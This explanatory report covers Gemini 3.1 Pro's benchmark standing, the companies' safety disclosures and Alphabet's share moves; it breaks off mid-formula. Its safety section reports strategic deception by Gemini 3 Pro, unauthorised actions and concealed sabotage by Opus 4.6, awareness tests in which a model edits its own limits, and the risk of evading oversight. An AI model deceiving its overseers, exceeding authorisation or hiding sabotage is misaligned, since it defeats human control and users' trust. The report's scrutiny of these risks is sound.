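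The difference in scoring may explain the opposite results. APEX-Agents measures how often a model completes a task on the first attempt, while GDPval-AA is scored by which version a judge prefers, so layout and thoroughness can decide a comparison even when both answers are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been better at reaching a required result than at presenting it. It still failed two-thirds of the APEX-Agents tasks, and its lead over Opus 4.6 was 3.7 points.

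## Independent rankings, and how long the lead lasted

On the day Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, Artificial Analysis wrote that "Google is once again the leader in AI." The firm's Intelligence Index gave the model 57 points, four more than Claude Opus 4.6. This was the best independent support for the claim that Google had retaken the lead, but other rankings placed the model lower. It was third on Epoch AI's index. Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) rated it just behind Opus 4.6 for text and sixth or seventh for web programming.

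### The Intelligence Index

In early 2026 the Intelligence Index combined ten tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis had made this version harder because older tests no longer separated the best models. The top score fell from 73 to about 50. The Index is a weighted average,

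Index = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the model's score on test i and wᵢ is that test's share of the total.

| Category | Tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (office tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | Neither |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), SciCode (scientific code) | Both |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (research physics) | All three |
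| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts), IFBench (following instructions) | AA-Omniscience |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led six of the ten tests, including every test in the coding and science categories, which made up half the Index. It led neither of the agent tests. Some of its leads were narrow, such as the one over Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench Hard. On CritPt it was more than five points ahead of the next model, but it still scored only 18%.

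The difference in cost was larger than the difference in scores:

| Model | Index | Cost of running all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $892 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 53 | $2,486 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 51 | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 57 million output tokens, a million more than Gemini 3 Pro, and cost $72 more to run. GPT-5.2 used 130 million, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. At list prices, GPT-5.2's output cost $1,820 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost $684, mostly because Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer tokens.

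Google gave Artificial Analysis access to the model before release, but Artificial Analysis chose and ran the tests itself. This avoids a weakness of Google's own table, in which each company had apparently chosen the settings for its own model.

### Fewer wrong guesses

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

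hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals).

The rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model answered 53% of the questions correctly, about the same as its predecessor. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore get about 24 wrong and decline 23. With the same accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro would have got about 41 wrong and declined only six.

This improvement is real, and it came almost entirely from the model declining to answer more often when it didn't know. It answered roughly 77 questions and got about 31% of them wrong, so the 50% rate doesn't mean that half its answers were false.

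Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in The Decoder's own initial fact-checking tests, verifying only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence, because verifying statements is a different task from recalling facts and The Decoder did not publish the test, but it is still a reason not to treat the lower hallucination rate as a measure of general reliability.

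### Third on Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights. It estimates a single capability for each model from whatever benchmark results are available, including Epoch's own tests and scores published by companies. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one used to compare students who have sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

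expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates all three quantities together, so a model gains most from doing well on benchmarks that other capable models find hard. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

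Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can provide different amounts of information. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. A steep slope makes small differences between models easier to see when their capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as third of 161 models at its release. In data Epoch AI published in the summer, GPT-5.3-Codex had 155.9 points, Opus 4.6 had 155.6 and Gemini had 155.1. The gap between first and third would amount to about four percentage points on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, and less than two on one like WeirdML.

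The order within this group is uncertain. When Epoch AI recalculated the scores in September, GPT-5.2 Pro also moved ahead of Gemini, which would put Gemini fourth at release. The leader's score of 156.2 was within Gemini's 90% interval of 152.5 to 157.1. The index is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the best models available, but it can't show which one was best.

### Arena votes

Arena measures which answers people prefer in blind comparisons. On its text ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro started with 1500 points, against 1505 for Opus 4.6 and 1478 for GPT-5.2, according to gentic.news' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Claims Benchmark Supremacy*. By the Elo formula, a five-point lead gives Opus a 50.7% chance of winning a comparison, so the two were practically tied.

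After further weeks of voting, Gemini was third on 8 April, behind two versions of Opus 4.6, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 was sixth. Google did better on questions about images, where its models held the first three places in February.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked lower in coding. Latent Space recorded it in sixth place for web development on release day, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* later reported seventh place in coding. These early rankings were also uncertain. On Arena's Code Arena ranking for HTML (2026), a Google model, probably Gemini 3.1 Pro, was third on 24 February, five days after its release, with only 222 votes. Its rating had a margin of error of 43 points either way, and Arena listed its possible rank as first to sixth.

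Arena also has to correct for influences on votes that are unrelated to answer quality. In May it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that these voters tended to favour the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

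### First on APEX-Agents

Gemini 3.1 Pro led one ranking of agents, the data company Mercor's APEX-Agents, by 3.7 points over Opus 4.6. Mercor, quoted by thezvi, said that Gemini had completed five tasks that no model had completed before. It came first in banking and consulting, while Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash kept a lead of 0.9 points in law.

### Why the rankings disagree

A single overall score hides differences in what models are good at. Epoch's page for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists scores of 74% for Gemini and 47% for Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. On MirrorCode, a software engineering test, Gemini scores 9% and Opus 33%. Which of the two ranks higher in an index therefore depends on how much weight the index gives to factual knowledge and to long programming jobs.

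*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, tries to deal with this by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. The four scores describe models better but no longer produce a single leader.

In June, Artificial Analysis changed the Index in a way that shows how much the choice of tests matters. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with newer versions, dropped IFBench and gave more weight to agent tasks. GDPval-AA alone now counted for 20%, and the customer-service test for another 14%. The earlier scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026):

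| Model | Old version, 7 June | New version, 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tripled in nine days, although Artificial Analysis had changed only the tests. The gap grew partly because of how the tests were weighted and partly because the new tests were harder. If Artificial Analysis had used the June version of the tests in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro might not have ranked first.

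The Index has changed again since then. All nine tests in version 5.0 are new or revised, according to a breakdown by Raschka, who writes guides to language models. Scores from February and December 2026 are therefore on different scales.

### What users reported

Early users often said Gemini 3.1 Pro gave excellent single answers but was frustrating to work with for hours. Many praised its SVGs (pictures drawn by writing code for each shape), especially the animated ones. One Reddit user built a space exploration game with it in about 20 prompts. Another user, quoted by Latent Space, said the model had improved a compiler more than GPT or Claude could.

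Most complaints were about long programming jobs. Aldo Cortesi, whom thezvi quotes, spent five hours with the model in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool. He found it better than before at calling tools and following prompts, but worse than Claude or Codex at planning and writing code. Another user, who compared the model to "a genius who struggles with office work," reported that it quickly solved a problem that Opus 4.6 had struggled with, then botched its edits to the code and ignored instructions.

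Others had more basic problems, such as empty replies or thousands of tokens repeating the word "Done". Eleanor Berger found the model very smart and better with tools than earlier Gemini models, but at first couldn't finish a session because of errors and usage limits. A few people saw no difference from Gemini 3 Pro.

This evidence is all anecdotal, as the quotations come from a few dozen people who chose to post, and thezvi and Latent Space chose which posts to include. Users also ran the model in different tools, some of which were failing in the first days, so faults in the model are hard to separate from faults in Google's software. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* mentions inefficient tool use as a common criticism of Google's models.

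Some measurements are consistent with these reports. On VoxelBench, where models build three-dimensional scenes from blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1725 points and GPT-5.2 had 1531, which gives Gemini an expected win rate of 75% against GPT-5.2. Gemini's weak results on GDPval-AA and in Arena's coding rankings fit the complaints. The reports may therefore be right about the general pattern, but we can't tell from them how common the faults were.

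### Fourteen days alone in first place

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on the Intelligence Index was undisputed for two weeks. On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, whose score also rounded to 57. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, by thezvi, called this a "virtual tie". Before rounding, Gemini was still ahead, by 57.2 to 56.8 in MEO Advisors' list.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much cheaper. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's model cost $2,950 to run on the Index. The article attributes this result to GPT-5.4 Pro, probably by mistake. It also says that the model used twice as many tokens as Gemini, which would have cost more than $20,000 at Pro's price of $180 per million output tokens.

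Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April and scored 57.28, according to Doroshenko. That is less than a tenth of a point above Gemini, far too small a difference to show that Claude was better. GPT-5.5 broke the three-way tie on 23 April with a score of 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

The length of the lead depends on how one treats ties:

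| Ranking | Position at release | When another model tied or passed it | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, alone in first place | First | 5 March (GPT-5.4 tied) | 14 |
| Intelligence Index, before rounding | First | 16 April (Claude Opus 4.7) | 56 |
| Intelligence Index, including shared first place | First | 23 April (GPT-5.5) | 63 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Third | Never led | 0 |
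| Arena, text | Just behind Opus 4.6 | Never led | 0 |
| Arena, web coding | Sixth or seventh | Never led | 0 |

It is harder to tell how long the APEX-Agents lead lasted. By 23 April, GPT-5.5 was first on APEX-Agents-AA, but Artificial Analysis runs that version, and its ranking is separate from Mercor's.

Two weeks is a short lead even for this field. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Google's previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, also led the index for longer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, holding first place for 23 days until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December.

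Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed competitive on price for longer than it led on scores. When GPT-5.5 came out, Gemini still matched Opus 4.7's Index score for about $900, compared with $4,800 for Opus. GPT-5.5 at medium effort reached the same score for about $1,200. But by June, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was within two points of Gemini on the new version of the Index and cost four cents per task.

### The models that followed

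First place changed hands repeatedly over the rest of the year, mostly between OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Release in 2026 | Model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | Tied on the Intelligence Index; its Pro version led Epoch's index |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | First on the Intelligence Index; its Pro version led Epoch's index |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | First on the Intelligence Index |
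| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | First on the Intelligence Index, and on Epoch's index in the September data |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | First on the Intelligence Index by 6 August; just behind Fable 5 on Epoch's |

The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the general public. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic scored it on an internal version of Epoch's index that includes many private benchmarks, so the result isn't comparable with public scores. Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class available to the public, led the Intelligence Index by four points, so the public rankings were probably missing the strongest model in April.

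The top-ranked model was also not always available. A week after Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis noted that nobody could use it, which left Opus 4.8 as the best available model. In several of its rankings, Arena later counted only the votes for Fable 5 cast from 1 July onwards.

Arena's text ratings moved much less than the benchmark indexes. In a list from September or later, Arena rated Fable 5 at 1506 and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at 1505. Either voters saw little difference in everyday answers, or their questions were too easy to show one.

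Google had no new Pro model to enter until the autumn. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash was the first Google model to pass Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch's index, on 13 August, 175 days after 3.1 Pro's release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed in September. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Intelligence Index in second place on 17 November, and a day later Artificial Analysis reported a small gain for Gemini 4 Neon over Gemini 4 Carbon. By early December the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 series.

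In late November, Epoch ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro 38th of 240 models, with 156 points to the top model's 173. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the top model's expected score would be about 97%.

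## What the companies reported about safety

A model that reasons and programs better may also be more useful to a hacker or harder for its developers to control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written policy for testing new models for such dangers. Each published safety results for its main February release, though Google published less than the other two.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

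Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The policy covers five risk areas, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Each area has at least one critical capability level, the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm if Google added no protections.

| Risk area | What a model at the critical level could do |
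|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to have the same effect |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result |
| Machine-learning research | Speed up AI progress substantially, or do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
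| Misalignment | Understand its situation and hide its actions so well that Google can't rule out a loss of human control |

Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that the protections make the risk acceptable. When judging this, it may consider what other companies' models can already do. Under the framework, if a rival has released an equally capable model with few protections, Google's own model probably adds little risk. The misalignment levels are exploratory, and Google does not tie them to release decisions.

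Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to leave what it calls a "safety buffer". If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Suppose c is the tested model's capability, A the alert threshold, L the critical level and g the most that capability can grow before the next test. Then

if c < A and A + g ≤ L, it follows that c + g < L.

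If the threshold is 80 and the critical level is 100, a model's score of 75 also covers its successors, provided they gain no more than 20 points. A gain of 30 would take a successor to 105, above the critical level. The argument therefore depends on the accuracy of Google's estimate of g, which is harder to make when progress is fast. Google tests at fixed intervals and when it detects a large jump in capability, and says it may test more often or move the threshold if the buffer looks too small.

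Google has recalibrated its thresholds once. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the CBRN threshold under version 3.0 of the framework, which Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. A later model that reaches fewer alert thresholds is therefore not necessarily less dangerous.

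### The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, and found that it reached none of the critical levels. The summary in Google DeepMind's model card is about three pages long and includes a table comparing the results with those for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Risk area | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and "occasionally actionable" information | "Highly accurate and actionable" information, but incomplete at critical stages |
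| Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 simulated attacks; alert threshold reached | More capable, but no figures; alert threshold reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 |
| Machine-learning research | 1.04 times the human baseline | 1.27 times the human baseline |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Almost 100% on three awareness challenges; similar on stealth |

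Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold only in cyber, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed that threshold. Once a model is over it, Google can no longer rely on the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, so it has to show directly that each new model is below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested one skill, such as exploiting a known flaw, but none of the 13 newer ones that simulated attacks with several stages. The simulated attacks were therefore the more informative test for its successor, but Google doesn't report in the card whether Gemini 3.1 Pro completed any of them.

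The CBRN result is also worse than "CCL not reached" suggests. In November, Google wrote that the model's information was only occasionally actionable. Three months later it dropped that qualification, leaving only the reassurance that the instructions lacked novelty or enough detail at critical stages. Testing in Deep Think mode may explain some of the change.

Google tested the model's ability to do machine-learning research with RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours. A score of 1 means the model matched a human-written solution. In one task, the model cut the running time of a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94.

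An average of 1.27 doesn't show that the model is a better researcher than the humans. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, it gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and counted the best attempt on all but one task. The tasks also have a clear goal and a score to aim for, whereas a research team has to decide what is worth trying. Still, Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's result as "substantially below" the alert threshold, but the new result only as "beneath" it. The card doesn't give the threshold as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the new result was.

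The manipulation test compares people who talk to the model with people who read flashcards containing common arguments. An odds ratio of 3.6 means that the odds of changing a belief were 3.6 times as high with the model. For example, if 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 47% of the model's users would. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had recruited 610 participants in the UK and instructed the model to persuade them, with manipulative techniques available but not required.

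The awareness challenges test whether a model can work out facts about its own setup and use them. In "max tokens", a configuration file severely limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task requires a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and edit the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on this and two other challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google placed it below the alert threshold because its results on the remaining challenges were uneven.

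Gemini 3.1 Pro's better situational awareness weakens a reassurance Google gave in November. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card doesn't mention the deception finding or any outside testing of the new model. It also doesn't report whether the model's written reasoning remained readable, which Google had checked for Gemini 3 Pro. Readability matters because Google proposes to protect against misalignment by monitoring that reasoning.

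The automated scores for everyday safety, such as refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, changed by at most a third of a percentage point.

### The Deep Think dispute

Google had released the updated Deep Think to AI Ultra subscribers and selected API users a week before the model card, without publishing any safety results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether there was a system card and wrote that it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one" after such a jump in capability. He was more worried that companies would have an incentive to publish nothing if critics examined only those that disclose risks.

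The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Google, after correcting an earlier statement, answered that its framework did not technically require anything for the update. Google added that it had run extra safety tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

If Google meant that no assessment was due, its position is hard to reconcile with the framework. Version 3.0 calls for an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its release was arguably the first external release of that model. Google had also advertised gold-medal-level results on the written papers of the 2025 physics and chemistry Olympiads, and a verified 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

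Google was right if it meant only that it did not have to publish anything. In the framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other organisations. It does not promise a public report on each model. The omission still departed from Google's own practice, since the previous generation had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Hassabis and colleagues also announced in November that safety testers had got Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers did.

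Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the larger problem. Most safety frameworks date from about 2023, before companies could raise a model's ability so much by using more computation on each answer. Brown argued that anyone willing to build the software and pay for the computation could already get far more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He therefore thought companies should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per problem. Tests on the standard model would then already cover a mode like Deep Think, which would bring few surprises. In a later conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against computation.

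Google's own cyber tests illustrate the point. For Gemini 3 Pro, the testers counted a challenge as solved if one of between 10 and 200 attempts succeeded. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% with 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98% with 200.

A model can thus pass or fail the same test depending on the tester's budget.

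Mowshowitz replied when people still thought that Deep Think was the old model in a better harness. He argued that if outsiders could already build an equally good harness, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at launch, and if they couldn't, the new harness needed its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is also part of the difficulty, so selling that ability ready-made gives a malicious user something new.

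Brown was right about testing in general, but the argument did little to excuse this release. Deep Think had a new core model, which no test of Gemini 3 Pro could have covered, however much computation the test used. The results Google eventually published were reassuring on one point, as Deep Think showed no sign of being more capable than the standard model in the cyber tests, even with a lot of computation.

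### What Google published afterwards

Google published those results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card on 19 February, seven days after the update. Mowshowitz thought a brief summary was much better than nothing but "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model. Google does not seem to have added much afterwards. In July, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. In late November, its *Model cards* had no separate entry for any version of Gemini 3 Deep Think.

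Google published a revised policy on 17 April. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "inference compute", the computation spent at run time, among the things testers should supply when they probe a model, which is a step towards what Brown had asked for. The new version also introduces tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover significant rather than severe risks.

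The same revision made it easier to skip a full assessment. Version 3.0 required one after any material increase in performance, while version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google's argument about Deep Think would have been easier to defend under the new wording.

Google published far more about its next Pro model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's safeguards, an overview of the frontier safety tests and CBRN risks in about 24 pages before discussing cybersecurity. It also has sections on independent testing and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach to general readers in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published the day the model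 opened to the public.

### The reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long, while Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is nine. The difference in safety reporting is smaller than the page counts suggest, because Anthropic's card also includes ordinary benchmark results and a section on the model's possible welfare, and because Google referred readers to its longer report on Gemini 3 Pro. But that report describes a different model, so it can't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved.

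Anthropic also published more that was unflattering. It reported that Opus 4.6 was sometimes too eager when operating a computer, taking actions its user had not authorised, and that it had become better at concealing sabotage in tests. The model had saturated Anthropic's cyber tests, so they could no longer measure its cyber capabilities. Google had faced much the same problem with its 12 hard challenges, but it did not discuss in its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro how informative the remaining tests were.

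OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reported that this was the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections that go with the classification.

Google DeepMind has a similar precautionary rule for when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. It concluded that it could rule this out for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's model was more dangerous, because the companies used different tests and defined their levels differently. OpenAI's level describes what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much severe harm the model would be expected to add. Neither company published results for the other's model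 on its own cyber tests, so outsiders have no common scale for comparing them.

### Did the pace of releases reduce disclosure?

The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but the evidence is mixed. Late safety reports were a problem before February 2026. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but had still not published one a week later. OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. February 2026 was an improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex all had safety reports on release day, although Deep Think did not.

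Competition also can't fully explain Google's short card, because Anthropic and OpenAI were in the same race and published more. Google may have regarded Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update that needed only a summary of what had changed. Its long report on Argon, after almost eight months without a new Pro model, fits the idea that more time leads to more disclosure. But Argon was also much more capable, and Google had first restricted it to cybersecurity partners, so we would expect a longer report anyway.

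Comparing many releases by the same company would provide better evidence. For each release, a researcher could record the time since the previous model, the delay before the safety report, and the number of risk areas with numerical results. If reports became less detailed when releases came closer together, even for models with similar gains in capability, pace would be a likely cause. Most of this information is public, but outsiders usually can't see how long the testers had, which planned tests the company dropped, or whether the tests used the final model. Google disclosed that the outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro, and its own main CBRN and misalignment tests, used a similar earlier version. It checked that the final version was not materially more capable, which makes the shortcut defensible, but a company with more time could have repeated the tests.

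The most direct evidence of haste is that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation. This concerns the quality of the testing rather than the amount of disclosure. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to report it. Google's nine-page document contains nothing comparable, which could mean that its testers had enough time or that Google left the subject out.

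## Alphabet's share price around the release

Alphabet's shares rose 4% on Friday 20 February 2026, the day after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several financial sites credited the model, but the US Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs that morning, and the shares had barely moved on the day of the release.

Alphabet has two widely traded classes of share, class A with voting rights and class C without, and their prices stay within a dollar or so of each other. The table gives class A closing prices, the first from Wealth Professional's *Mag 7 member’s AI win pushes it into US$4 trillion club* and the others from the data service Stock Alarm.

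| Date in 2026 | Event | Close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Apple announcement | $331.86 | about +1.0% |
| 2 February | Highest close before the release | $343.69 | +1.7% |
| 17 February | Lowest close of the sell-off | $302.02 | −1.2% |
| 18 February | Day before the release | $303.33 | +0.4% |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $302.85 | −0.2% |
| 20 February | Tariff ruling | $314.98 | +4.0% |

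### From Gemini 3 to the February sell-off

Two days after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, an Alphabet share cost about $289, based on the one-year return in YCharts' *Alphabet, Inc. (GOOGL)*. By 2 February, the price had risen 19%. In *Google Gemini Pro 3.1*, Malik (2026) credits Gemini 3 with lifting the shares. This is plausible because one of the biggest daily gains came on 24 November, six days after the launch.

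The rise was far from steady. Class C shares fell 2.3% on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They fell 3.1% on 17 December, when Google released Gemini 3 Flash, according to Stock Alarm. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so the second fall does not show that investors disliked Gemini 3 Flash.

On 12 January Alphabet announced that Apple would base its next AI models on Gemini. Class A shares rose by as much as 1.7% to a record $334.04, and Alphabet became the fourth company to reach a market value of $4 trillion, according to Profit's *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this made it slightly more valuable than Apple.

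According to a Reuters report published by Profit, Alphabet "briefly" hit a market value of $4 trillion on 12 January. It may also have closed above that level. The Motley Fool Australia's *Alphabet (NASDAQ: GOOG) Share Price and News* gives a market value for 20 February that implies about 12.1 billion shares, which were worth about $4.02 trillion at the 12 January closing price.

The Apple news accounted for little of this. Alphabet had been worth nearly $3.98 trillion the day before, so it gained about $40 billion that day. The 1% rise was also smaller than the shares' typical daily movement that winter.

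After the record close of 2 February, the shares fell 12% in ten trading days, cutting Alphabet's value by roughly $500 billion. S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026) describes sharp falls in software and insurance shares, as investors feared that newly released AI tools would replace those companies' services. Malik also mentions worries about how much the big technology companies, including Google, planned to spend.

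### Six explanations for 20 February

Alphabet's share price rise on 20 February added about $140 billion to the company's value. It was the stock's largest gain since 24 November, according to TIKR's *Here's Why Alphabet Stock Rose 4% Today*, which attributes it to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the tariff ruling. Other writers gave different explanations.

Kumar's *Why is Alphabet stock soaring over 4% today?* (2026) linked the rise in Alphabet's shares to the release of Gemini to business customers and a commerce partnership in Asia. StockStory's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) identified the partner as Sea Ltd. Google and Sea planned a prototype AI agent that would shop for users on Shopee, Sea's online marketplace. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) instead linked the rise to a partnership with the property website Zillow.

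The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that Google was giving more financial support to data-centre companies to sell more of its AI chips. Google was also discussing investing about $100 million in one of them, Fluidstack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google could reportedly invest $100M in AI cloud operator Fluidstack* (2026).

Ballesteros (2026), in *Alphabet (GOOG) Jumps 4% as Dividend Looms*, attributed the rise to investors preparing for the next dividend. This is the least likely explanation, because the dividend was 21 cents a share and the shares rose by $12.13.

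The tariff ruling best fits the timing of the rise in Alphabet's share price. Sosnick (2026) recorded in *Huge News, Mediocre Response* that the court announced it at 10 a.m. in New York, half an hour after the stock market opened. Class C shares closed at $303.56 on Thursday, opened at $304.80 on Friday, had reached $314.80 by 11:05 and closed at $314.90. So $10.00 of the day's $11.34 gain came in the first 95 minutes of trading.

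Still, the ruling did not move the whole market much. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had been switching between small gains and losses before the ruling and ended the day up 0.7%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street keeps calm after the Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s tariffs* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump Tariffs* (2026) reported that traders in prediction markets had already considered this outcome more likely than not. If the ruling was the main cause of the move in Alphabet's shares, it must have mattered more for Alphabet than for most companies.

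### An event study

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement comes from news about the company. The method has four steps:

1. Take the share's daily returns (percentage changes in price) over a period before the event and estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the market. This sensitivity is called beta. A share with a beta of 1.2 typically rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%.
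2. Multiply beta by the market's return on the day of the event to get the return one would expect without any news about the company.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Compare the abnormal return with how much the share usually moves on its own. An abnormal return of 1% means little if the share often moves that much without any news.

In symbols, if R is the share's return, M the market's return and β its beta,

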